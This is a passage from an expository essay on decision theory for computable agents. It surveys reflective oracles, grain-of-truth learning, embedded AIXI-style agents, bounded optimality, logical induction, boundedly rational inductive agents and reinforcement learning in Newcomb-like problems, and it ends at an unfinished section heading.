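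One can answer that UDT is a theory of policies and was never meant to specify how long an agent should think. *What makes a theory of intelligence useful* similarly separates theories of the best policy when the environment can read it from theories of how to build an agent with limited computing power. But Soares and Fallenstein object to standard decision theories because those theories don't describe an ideal "suitable for approximation by artificial systems", and it is fair to apply the same test to UDT.

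*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results on when agents using several versions of UDT would keep their own way of deciding. An agent who foresaw Drescher's problem would want to change any procedure that was going to use the forecast against her, so a version of UDT that needs no such change would have to deal with that problem.

The problem does not undermine the ideal. In Dai's lookup-table picture, the creator compares whole tables and works out how the predictor would respond to each, so the chosen table's output is "one box" however much computing the creator does. The agent with a billion steps loses because she recalculates her choice after learning the forecast, and giving her a trillion steps would not bring her any closer to that table.

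## Can equally powerful agents predict one another with the help of an oracle?

In 1987 the economist Ken Binmore imagined a game whose players were Turing machines that exchanged complete descriptions of themselves before playing. A perfectly rational machine ought to predict its opponents, since it has their full descriptions, and a universal machine can do this by running their programs. But it can't predict them perfectly and "simultaneously participate in the action of the game". Binmore took this to be the sense in which perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal.

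Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, quote Binmore and illustrate the difficulty with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins $1 if the choices are the same, and the mismatcher wins $1 if they differ. Suppose both are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If the matcher is going to play heads and the mismatcher predicts this, the mismatcher plays tails. But if the matcher predicts that, it plays tails too. Whatever the two programs choose, at least one of them has failed to predict the other or failed to act on its prediction. If they try to predict each other by running each other's code, they run forever, like two CopyBots.

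A halting oracle doesn't help if both players have one, because it can't answer every question about programs that call it. If only one player had a stronger oracle, the players would no longer be equally powerful.

### The questions a reflective oracle answers

Fallenstein and colleagues describe an oracle that answers questions about programs that can call that same oracle. The programs can also toss coins, so each has some probability of returning 1. A question consists of a program M, which must halt with probability 1 and return either 0 or 1, and a fraction p between 0 and 1. It means roughly "Is the probability that M returns 1 greater than p?" An oracle is reflective if it follows two rules:

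- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle always answers "yes".
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle always answers "no".

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, or at random with any odds. Random answers are independent, so asking the same question twice may produce two different answers.

This freedom gets around the diagonal argument. Suppose a contrarian agent facing Newcomb's problem asks the oracle, "Is my chance of taking only box B greater than one half?" She takes both boxes if the answer is "yes" and only box B (one-boxes) if it is "no". If her chance of one-boxing were above one half, the oracle would always answer "yes", and she would never one-box. If it were below one half, the oracle would always answer "no", and she would always one-box. So her chance is exactly one half, and the oracle must answer "yes" half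 the time. If she asked about 30% instead, she would one-box 30% of the time, and the oracle would answer "yes" 70% of the time.

She can't escape by working out the exact probability and reacting to it. She can narrow it down by repeated halving, and ten questions place it within an interval of width 1/1024. But no number of questions will tell her that it is exactly one half, so she can't apply a rule that treats exactly one half differently from very slightly more.

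The oracle gives the correct odds for her choice but doesn't predict the choice itself. Suppose the predictor asks the oracle the same question and fills box B if the answer is "yes". The answer it gets is independent of the one she gets, so its prediction is right only half the time. The same predictor is always right about an agent who always takes one box. This fits Wolpert's theorem about mutual prediction.

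The definition also covers programs that may never halt. The oracle divides the probability of not halting between the outputs 0 and 1, in proportions the definition doesn't specify, so its answers don't reveal whether a program halts.

### Why such an oracle exists

The two rules are circular, because the oracle's answers affect what programs do, and what programs do determines which answers are correct. To show that a reflective oracle exists, we have to find answers that are still correct after every program has reacted to them. This is easy if we consider only the contrarian agent. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers "yes" to her question, so she one-boxes with probability 1 − x.

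| Value of x | Her chance of one-boxing | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Above 1/2 | x = 1 |
| Exactly 1/2 | Exactly 1/2 | Any x from 0 to 1 |
| Above 1/2 | Below 1/2 | x = 0 |

Only x = 1/2 meets its own requirement. If the oracle had to give a fixed answer in the borderline case, the middle row would also require x to be 0 or 1, and no value of x would work.

The general proof does this for all questions at once:

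1. Write down a probability of "yes" for every question and a probability of returning 1 for every program.
2. Ask which new lists would be acceptable, given this one. Each "yes" probability must obey the two rules. Each program's probability must follow from its first step, so that a program that begins with a coin toss gets the average of its two continuations, and one that begins with an oracle call gets an average weighted by the oracle's odds.
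3. Apply an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. It guarantees that some list is acceptable given itself.

The theorem requires the acceptable lists to form a set without gaps, which they do because the oracle may answer at random in borderline cases. John Nash used Kakutani's theorem in 1950 to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. The two results are connected, since for suitable finite sets of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues construct an ordinary game whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers.

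### Agents that choose causally

To use the oracle, an agent needs a program that describes what would happen if it took each action. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. The agent rescales the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, here by dividing by $20, which gives u(0) = 1 and u(1) = 0.75. It then writes a program that returns 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2,

which is 0.375 here, and asks the oracle whether this is greater than one half. The answer is "yes" if action 1 is better and "no" if action 0 is better, so the agent takes action 0 and gets $20. If the actions are equally good, the answer may be random, but then either action will do. This deals with the exact ties that could keep a program working on FDT's formula forever.

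The same method works when the payoffs depend on another agent that also consults the oracle. In matching pennies, let n be the chance that the mismatcher plays heads. The matcher wins with probability n by playing heads and 1 − n by playing tails, so its program returns 1 with probability (n − (1 − n) + 1)/2 = n. In effect, the matcher asks the oracle whether the mismatcher plays heads more than half the time, and the mismatcher asks whether the matcher plays tails more than half the time. Each plays heads if the answer is "yes".

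If n were above one half, the matcher would always play heads. The mismatcher would then always play tails, making n zero. If n were below one half, the matcher would always play tails and the mismatcher always heads, making n one. Both cases are contradictory, so n must be one half, and similar reasoning shows that m is too.

This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents built this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. In classical game theory, the description of a game has to list the players, but here each agent models the world as a single program, and its opponents are parts of that program like any other.

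The agents follow CDT, so they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the twin prisoner's dilemma, so two copies with a reflective oracle both defect. Being able to predict each other doesn't make agents reason as TDT or FDT recommends.

A programmer could instead give the agent a model in which its twin's move changes along with its own. But someone would have to decide which parts of the world change with the agent's move. This is the same problem as finding FDT's graph, and the oracle doesn't solve it. Randomness creates another difficulty, because two exact copies that ask the oracle about the same tie can get different answers. Neither copy can then be sure that the other will make the same move.

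### The grain of truth problem

Those agents start with a model of the world that already contains their opponents' programs. A more realistic player starts out unsure of its opponents' strategies and has to learn them. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn by Bayes' rule in a game that repeats forever. They showed that the players learn to predict each other and end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some probability, however small, to what the others actually do.

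It is easy to find a small set of strategies that includes each player's best response to what she expects the other to do. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) repeats an example by Kalai and Lehrer about a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the set cooperates until some chosen round, or until anyone defects, and then defects forever. A player who is fairly sure that her opponent will first defect in round 10 does best to defect from round 9, which is also a strategy in the set. So each player's best strategy is always one that the other had considered possible. But the set is tiny, and it works only for this one game.

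*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that arises with larger sets of strategies. Suppose the first player's best strategy is missing from the set that the second player considers. Adding it changes the second player's beliefs and therefore her best strategy, which may now be missing from the first player's set. Adding that one changes the first player's best strategy, and so on. Including every possible strategy from the start doesn't help, because there are uncountably many and no prior can give each of them a positive probability.

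The same problem affects AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers, roughly, every environment that a program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans perfectly given those beliefs. But no program can compute AIXI's choices, so AIXI doesn't consider environments that contain a second AIXI.

Reflective oracles let equally powerful agents predict one another without getting stuck in a loop. A program with the oracle can carry out a best response to its beliefs about the strategies of other programs with the oracle, so that best response belongs to the same set of strategies.

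Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this idea in 2016. They also proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning that an ordinary program can keep revising its guesses at the oracle's behaviour until they settle on the right values, though one may never know when they have settled. The original existence proof gave no way to find a reflective oracle, and the oracle's answers looked as if they might be far harder to compute than the answers to the halting problem. A halting oracle is limit computable too, because a program can guess "runs forever" about any other program and change its guess if that program stops.

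Their agents learned by Thompson sampling: each picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to how much it believes it, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Kalai and Lehrer's players don't experiment at random. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 paper therefore didn't fully state or prove a solution to the original problem. They give one, and cover both kinds of player:

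- If the players know the game, the game repeats forever, and each player's beliefs cover every strategy computable with the oracle, then play eventually comes as close as one likes to a Nash equilibrium.
- If the players don't know the game, there are limit-computable strategies using Thompson sampling that work in every computable game with several players. For any margin, however small, the probability that each player is within that margin of its best response approaches 1.

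The first result is surprising in matching pennies, where the players end up choosing heads about half the time even though a player who maximises her expected winnings never needs to randomise. The theorem allows this because the set need not contain the deterministic versions of the players' best strategies, and a strategy that breaks ties by asking the oracle can be random.

These players are still causal reasoners, because a best response treats the other players' strategies as fixed. They may cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma because defecting now could provoke defection later, but they would defect in a single round against a copy of themselves.

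### Agents that predict themselves

In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own later actions rather than planning its whole future, and picks the action that looks best given that prediction. They left open whether Self-AIXI's own strategy is among those it considers possible. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct a self-predicting agent that does consider its own strategy possible. But Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so it learns nothing new about other agents from its own actions.

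Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, merge the two sets of beliefs. Their "embedded" agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which specifies how the agent and everything else behave. The agent updates these beliefs on its own actions and observations. It chooses as EDT recommends, so it can treat its own cooperation as evidence that similar agents will cooperate.

Whether it does cooperate depends on how strongly it suspects that the other agent is like it. Meulemans and colleagues work through a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, in which each agent cares only about the current round. Initially, each gives probability α to the hypothesis that the other uses exactly the same strategy. Otherwise, it thinks the other's strategy is an independent draw from the same distribution. Let c be its current confidence that it faces a copy, and r the chance that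 an unrelated opponent would cooperate this round. Then

cooperating is worth 2c + 2(1 − c)r, and
defecting is worth 1 + 2(1 − c)r.

The second term is the same in both, so the agent cooperates if c is above one half.

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 10%, that 5% of unrelated players always defect, and that in each round half of the others who have not yet cooperated do so. The two agents are copies, so they always make the same move, and each match makes the copy hypothesis more likely.

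| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Chance that an unrelated player would have defected in all of them | Confidence that the other is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10.0% | Defect |
| 1 | 52.5% | 17.5% | Defect |
| 2 | 28.8% | 27.9% | Defect |
| 3 | 16.9% | 39.7% | Defect |
| 4 | 10.9% | 50.4% | Cooperate |

Both cooperate from the fifth round on. But if α were below about 4.8%, their confidence would never reach one half, because an unrelated player who always defects would remain the better explanation. Two exact copies would then defect forever, even though their predictions of each other kept improving.

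Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large because a preference for simple hypotheses favours a universe with two identical agents, which takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They prove that simplicity-based beliefs of the kind AIXI uses always link the agent's behaviour to its environment to some degree. But the strength of the link depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity, which they acknowledge is an arbitrary choice. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular pair of copies will cooperate.

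The general results concern two new kinds of equilibrium. In a "subjective embedded equilibrium", each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Embedded agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in repeated games. If they also start with the same beliefs, they come close to an "embedded equilibrium", in which everyone agrees about how the others would have behaved if one agent had acted differently. Mutual cooperation between twins in a single round can be an embedded equilibrium, though it is never a Nash equilibrium. If the agents see no link between their own strategies and anyone else's, they come close to Nash equilibria, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

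A reflective oracle provides the grain of truth here too. An embedded version of AIXI can have beliefs about every universe computable with the oracle, including universes it shares with other agents like itself. Outside repeated games with known payoffs, though, reaching a subjective equilibrium guarantees little. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in any environment, any set of deterministic strategies is a subjective equilibrium under some beliefs. For example, an agent convinced that departing from its routine would be disastrous might never do so, and so never learn that it was wrong. They also show that agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on self-prediction after that, including Self-AIXI, can get stuck with inferior strategies, which refutes a conjecture by Catt and colleagues.

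### Is this FDT?

An FDT agent with the same doubts about its opponent would make the same moves as in the table above. It would treat its copy's move as changing with its own and an unrelated opponent's move as fixed, which gives the same two formulas. Meulemans and colleagues set FDT aside in a footnote, describing it as hard to formalise in their setting and not closely related to current prediction models.

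Embedded agents agree with FDT about twins, but for different reasons. They disagree with FDT when actions are correlated with something that doesn't depend on the agent's decision procedure. Embedded agents use any such correlation, and Meulemans and colleagues note that the link between an agent and its environment could in principle be arbitrary. In the smoking lesion problem, an embedded agent that believed smoking was evidence of the lesion would refrain, whereas an FDT agent would smoke. Like other followers of EDT, an embedded agent also differs from FDT by taking both boxes when it can see the million and by refusing to pay in the counterfactual mugging once the coin has landed heads.

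They also need something much like FDT's graph. EDT can't evaluate an action that the agent is certain not to take, so Meulemans and colleagues require every action to have some positive probability. A broad enough set of hypotheses ensures this, since it includes a universe in which everything happens at random. An exact equilibrium may still involve complete certainty, which they treat as the limit of less certain beliefs. For twins, they give mutual cooperation probability 1 − ε and mutual defection probability ε, then let ε shrink to zero. For every positive ε, if one twin defects, the other does too, so cooperation is best.

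Other beliefs with the same limit recommend defecting. If the agent assigned the remaining probability ε to the case in which it defects and the other cooperates, defecting would look better for every ε. The definition of an embedded equilibrium avoids this ambiguity by including a distribution that specifies how the agents' strategies depend on each other, which nature or a designer has to supply. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly assume that Fiona already has her graph. An oracle provides neither the distribution nor the graph.

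We can't tell from cooperation alone which theory an agent follows. Meulemans and colleagues describe causal agents that also end up cooperating when each gives enough probability to the hypothesis that the environment copies its current move. They cooperate because each wrongly believes that its cooperation causes the other's.

### Everyone has to use the same oracle

All the constructions with reflective oracles assume that the players share one. There are many reflective oracles, and they can lead to different equilibria. Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each must keep left or right. Under one oracle both keep left, and under another both keep right. Each oracle is correct about drivers who consult it, but if one driver consults the first and the other consults the second, they crash. The drivers can't work out from the road which oracle to use, so assuming that they share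 one already gives them some of the coordination that a convention would provide.

Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a fixed point that everyone knows, and say their result makes Nash equilibria natural only "insofar as it is natural to supply players with a common reflective oracle". Separately written FairBots don't need a common oracle, but they follow one fixed rule, whereas an agent with a reflective oracle can respond to any program that uses the same oracle.

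The assumption that the players share an oracle can be partly defended. Fallenstein and colleagues make the oracle part of the world by supposing that a program with access to it can compute the laws of physics. Everyone in such a world would share the oracle without having to agree on one, but this is a modelling assumption, and they offer no evidence that our world is like that. A single reflective oracle can also serve agents with different initial beliefs, so the players don't need to agree on much else.

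Meulemans and colleagues offer an alternative called a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that considers all programs of a certain kind, including programs that consult the predictor itself. It assigns no outcomes to programs that never halt, and it resembles the prediction models in machine learning more closely. But it requires more agreement between agents, who must all start with the same beliefs. They can also consult it only a limited number of times per action, so they can't plan over an infinite future as agents with a reflective oracle can. Meulemans and colleagues leave combining the two approaches to future work.

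Wyeth and colleagues also say they use computability theory only as a conceptual tool, since an ordinary program can approximate their solution as closely as one likes. The drivers would then need to run the same approximation instead of sharing an oracle. If they stop it at different times, one may be left with a guess that the program would later have revised, and neither can tell whether their own guess would still change.

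## What standard of choice can an agent with finite time meet?

Suppose someone shows an agent a program and offers her $100 for correctly saying whether it halts. Nobody has predicted her answer, and it affects only the prize, so CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend giving the true answer. An agent who made the best choice for every program would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

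Anyone with the source code of an agent that always answers can write a program that the agent gets wrong, as in Strachey's proof. Switching to another decision theory doesn't prevent this.

Under standard probability theory, an agent often cannot be unsure whether the program halts. If it halts, writing out its run proves that it does, and a perfect Bayesian is certain of everything she could prove from what she is certain of. CDT and EDT in their usual forms therefore assume logical omniscience, which no real agent has. A defender of these theories might reply that the agent only has to do what is best given her beliefs, but this reply often fails because it relies on her being allowed to doubt whether the program halts.

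So FDT isn't unusual in having an ideal that no program can reach, but it has an extra difficulty. An agent who follows it must work out what would change if her own function returned a different output from the one it actually returns, and must recognise other programs that compute the same function. The halting prize involves neither task. An agent with a halting oracle could win the prize for every ordinary program and still not know which graph to use in Newcomb's problem.

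### How far out of reach is the ideal?

An ordinary program can approximate some uncomputable ideals but not others. The ones it can approximate are limit-computable functions, which are exactly the functions that a program with a halting oracle can compute. Harder functions need stronger oracles.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) applies this scale to Hutter's idealised agent AIXI. AIXI as originally defined is not even limit computable, for two reasons. Two actions may have exactly the same value, and such ties are hard to detect, as they are for FDT's formula. The original definition of value also assumes that the agent survives forever, which makes value harder to compute. Leike and Hutter avoid the first problem by accepting any action within a small margin ε of the best, and the second by defining value one step at a time.

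| Agent with an unlimited future | Finding the best action | Coming within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Already knows its environment, which is computable | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, original definition of value | Not limit computable | Not limit computable |
| AIXI, step-by-step definition of value | Needs at most one oracle stronger than halting | Limit computable |

Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal for a perfect agent should be limit computable, because otherwise it would be "useless to guide practical research". A limit-computable ideal has an "anytime algorithm", a program that gives a provisional answer whenever someone stops it.

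This standard is a reasonable minimum, but a weak one. Even the halting prize meets it. Yet if a program takes a trillion steps to halt and the agent must answer after a million, she will be wrong and have no warning. The same margin ε would deal with ties in FDT, but nobody can say how computable FDT is until someone defines its graph.

### Judging programs instead of choices

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian object that theories of rationality specify the best action, while a designer controls only the agent's program. A chess program might always find the best move but take 10^50 times too long. They call a way of behaving "feasible" on a given machine if some program running on it can produce each action when it is needed. This requirement is much stricter than computability.

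An agent could try to choose the best amount of thinking for each decision. But working that out also takes time, and is often harder than the original decision. Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by comparing whole programs. A bounded-optimal program for machine M and a set of environments E is

the program l that maximises V(l, M, E), among all programs M can run,

where V is the average value of what happens when M runs l, including the effects of any delay. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess. By definition, the computer can run it, though nobody knows which it is.

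In simpler cases, Russell and Subramanian can find the best program. They describe a mail-sorting machine that must read each address before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give results worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. If there are always ten seconds between letters, the machine should run only the slowest procedure. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in those ten seconds, the slowest procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing, so running it alone is worth 0.21 on average. Running the procedures in order from quickest to slowest is worth 0.25, because the machine usually has an answer ready when the next letter arrives.

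In their definition, the environment responds only to the agent's actions. If we let the environment read the agent's program as well, V includes whatever a predictor does after reading that program. The best program then takes one box in Newcomb's problem and pays in the counterfactual mugging. In Drescher's problem, it prints "one box" before it has time to work out the forecast. This standard also counts the time an agent spends thinking, which FDT's diagrams leave out.

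Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, object that Russell and Subramanian move the decision from the agent to her designer, who has to find the agent's program. Designing a bounded-optimal agent is generally hard, and a designer whom someone else is predicting could face the same paradoxes as the agent.

### Charging for computation

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, leave the choice to the players but assign a cost to computation. In their opening example, a player sees a random odd number and may say whether it is prime. She gets $2 if she is right, loses $1,000 if she is wrong, and gets $1 if she declines. She should always work out the answer if computation is free, however long the number is, but decline if the calculation would cost more than the extra dollar. Guessing is worthwhile only if she is more than about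 99.9% sure.

Players in this framework choose Turing machines, and their payoffs depend on the machines' outputs and on a measure of complexity such as running time. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) applies the framework to a single agent, such as one who must decide whether a number is prime. She can't choose her machine with full knowledge of the number, because the best machine would then print the right answer without calculating anything. She may also not know how long a machine will run. The paper represents her ignorance with "impossible" states, including some in which a composite number is prime.

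These states are counterpossibles in a theory that has nothing to do with predictors, which gives defenders of FDT some support. But the states only describe what the agent doesn't know. FDT also needs an account of what a predictor would have done in an impossible state where the agent's function returned something else.

A theory in which computation lowers an agent's utility can also assign a value to help with a calculation. Halpern and colleagues imagine a secret worth $1,000,000 in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. An agent who learns the first 20 digits learns nothing about the secret itself, so standard theory gives the digits no value. But the agent now has about a million combinations to try instead of about a trillion.

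When computing reduces a player's payoff in this way, a game may have no Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that choosing at random reduces the payoff more than always making the same move. If one player randomises, the other can do at least as well with some fixed move while avoiding the extra reduction. But if both make fixed moves, at least one of them would gain by switching. Halpern and Pass prove that equilibria exist under certain conditions, for example if randomising brings no extra reduction. The regress that Russell and Subramanian wanted to avoid remains, because Halpern and Pass assume that players already know how much each machine reduces their payoff and can work out which is best with no further reduction.

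Limits on computing sometimes help every player in a game. If two players with unlimited computing power know how many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma they will play, defection is their only equilibrium strategy. Russell and Subramanian describe a theorem of Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, the players have an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

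### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

An agent who must act before finishing a calculation needs a sensible probability for its result. Standard probability theory can't provide one, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

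*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Every day, the reasoner sets new prices and a theorem prover publishes more proven statements. Traders are programs that see the prices and decide what to buy and sell. A trader's running time on day n can be at most some polynomial in n.

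A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, counting every outcome that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind exploits its prices. Traditional arguments for probability theory use a stricter test, which a reasoner fails if any bookmaker could make it lose for certain, and a bookmaker can do so by knowing one theorem that the reasoner doesn't.

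Garrabrant and colleagues show how an ordinary program can pass their test:

1. List all the permitted traders, by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit.
2. Give each trader a budget, and shrink any trade that could lose more than the budget allows.
3. Combine the traders into one firm, with less weight on those further down the list, so that the firm exploits the market if any trader does.
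4. On each day n, search for prices at which the firm can't gain more than $2^−n from that day's trades, whatever turns out to be true.

The firm's winnings never exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is less than $1 after any number of days, so the firm doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any trader. If traders respond smoothly to prices, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the prices in step 4 exist. Roughly, the program searches for prices at which the firm would make no trades except buying for about $1 or selling for about $0, which can't make a noticeable profit.

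Smoothness also deals with the contrarian agent's trick. Consider the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would satisfy them. Because they can't, suitable prices exist. Over time, a logical inductor's price for statements like this approaches 50 cents. A reflective oracle gets a similar result by answering at random, but a logical inductor doesn't need an oracle.

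If no efficient method predicts distant digits of π, a logical inductor learns to give each one a 10% chance of being a 7. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) applies the criterion to halting. For any efficiently generated list of programs that all halt, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to the nth program halting approaches 1 as n grows, even if the programs run for far longer than n steps. If the programs on the list never halt, the inductor learns not to expect the nth to halt within any computable number of steps.

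This doesn't contradict Turing's theorem, because the guarantees concern long lists. The inductor can be badly wrong about any one program, and nobody can calculate in general how long it will take to improve. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and it doesn't make decisions.

Yudkowsky proposed getting probabilities from a human mathematician, and Dai proposed getting them from an intuition subroutine. Logical induction gives these probabilities a definite meaning, but it offers no guarantee about counterpossibles. Once a theorem is proved, the probability that it is false goes to zero, and nothing ensures that probabilities conditional on its being false make sense. So Fiona can't rely on a logical inductor to work out what would follow if her function returned "two boxes".

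### Learning which promises to trust

Oesterheld and colleagues try to do without counterpossibles. In their theory, an agent makes an endless series of decisions, each with finitely many options and rewards between 0 and 1. Only the option she takes has a reward, and the theory does not define what rewards the others would have given.

In one example, an agent can take a guaranteed 0.6 or bet on the 10^100th binary digit of π, winning 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Standard theory's only guidance is to calculate the digit and choose accordingly, which is probably impossible in practice. If she can't predict such digits better than chance, it seems rational to value the bet at 0.5 and take the 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues require her to learn this over a series of similar choices, not to get it right the first time.

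Another example shows that no deterministic agent can always know what its options are worth and take the better one. One option always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program takes the 0.5 in this same problem, and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent takes the 0.5, the other option was worth 1, and if it takes the other option, that option is worth 0. Either way, it has chosen the worse option.

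Their criterion compares the agent with a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward, while the agent chooses an option and estimates her own reward. She is a "boundedly rational inductive agent", or BRIA, if she meets two conditions:

- In the long run, her estimates aren't higher on average than the rewards she gets.
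- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than she estimates, she tests it again and again by taking the options it recommends, and its rewards in those tests fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose she faces the trap repeatedly. The hypothesis "take the 0.5, and expect 0.5" is right whenever she tests it, so no series of tests can discredit it. Her estimates must therefore be at least 0.5 from some point on, and her average reward must match them. Since the other option pays 0 whenever she takes it, she must take the 0.5 nearly every time.

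The same reasoning applies to repeated choices between a bet on digits of π and a guaranteed amount x, which changes from round to round. A hypothesis that recommends x and promises x always has its promise met. Another recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 0.5, and if the digits are unpredictable for her, its record in tests keeps improving. She must therefore estimate her reward as at least the larger of x and 0.5, and then earn that estimate. She can do that only by betting when x is below 0.5 and taking x when it is above, with exceptions that become negligible.

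To show that BRIAs exist, Oesterheld and colleagues construct an agent that holds an auction among hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis can bid up to the reward it promises, but no more than its wealth. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 for betting on digits of π loses about 0.4 on average each time it wins the auction, so it soon runs out of money. Small allowances ensure that poor hypotheses can always bid again later, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, and so does the agent's average overestimate.

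The auction takes only slightly more time than the hypotheses do. If the hypotheses run in time proportional to g(t) in round t, the agent can run in g(t) multiplied by a factor that grows arbitrarily slowly. Except in trivial cases, it can't run within g(t) itself, so the hypotheses it considers never include a BRIA. Lloyd's result about deciders has the same form.

### When two such agents meet

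Suppose two BRIAs repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, rescaled to fit between 0 and 1, and each cares only about the current round. Before rescaling, a player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of play in which both players average more than that, some pair of BRIAs comes as close to the pattern as one likes. Such patterns include constant cooperation, but also defecting 99% of the time and cooperating the rest.

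Cooperation can last because a hypothesis is judged only by the rewards it actually produces. Suppose one hypothesis recommends defecting and promises a reward of 2.5. If both agents happen to test it in the same rounds, each gets 1, which is less than promised. If they test it in different rounds, the one testing it gets 3, and both learn to defect. The criterion allows both outcomes, so it doesn't settle whether BRIAs should cooperate.

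Exact twins, meaning two identical deterministic BRIAs with identical histories, always make the same move, so a twin that follows "cooperate, and expect 2" always gets 2. By the argument used for the trap, both must learn to cooperate nearly every time. They don't need to know that they are twins or imagine their function returning something else.

BRIAs also learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and Oesterheld and colleagues say that BRIAs generally agree with EDT. But BRIAs don't always share EDT's weaknesses. Suppose the smoking lesion problem repeats with new people, and the lesion doesn't affect the auction's outcome. Smokers in the agent's record then get cancer no more often than nonsmokers, so the agent learns to smoke, as FDT recommends.

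### Reinforcement learning

Many AI systems learn in a simpler way, called value-based reinforcement learning. The learner estimates how much reward each action brings, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when rewards depend on the learner's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it takes each action.

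In this version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 with probability p, where p is the learner's own chance of taking one box. The other box always holds 5. The learner's average reward is 5 + 5p, so it does best by always taking one box, which gets it 10. But for any given p, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one. A learner that nearly always takes one box gets about 10, and when it occasionally tries taking both, it gets about 15. It therefore starts taking both more often, the opaque box is full less often, and the learner ends up with about 5.

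A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one, given how the world responds to that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner keeps exploring, has accurate estimates in the limit and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner that stops exploring early could get stuck on taking one box, which earns more in this problem.

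This result depends on a predictor that knows the learner's probabilities but can't foresee its experiments. The same kind of predictor misled the agent that used a logical inductor. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor instead forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy, the learner faces an ordinary problem and can discover that one-boxing pays more. They consider their own version more realistic for AI systems, which can choose pseudo-randomly even if others know their source code.

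Some learners never settle. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and a learner that always favours its top-rated action can't do that. Learners whose probabilities change gradually with their estimates can do better. In a version where meeting Death in Aleppo is still worth 5 and escaping is worth 10, they usually settled on the best policy, choosing Aleppo two-thirds of the time, provided their randomness faded slowly enough. In rock-paper-scissors with a heavy penalty for losing, simulated learners kept changing their favourite move in longer and longer cycles.

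### An agent that compares whole policies

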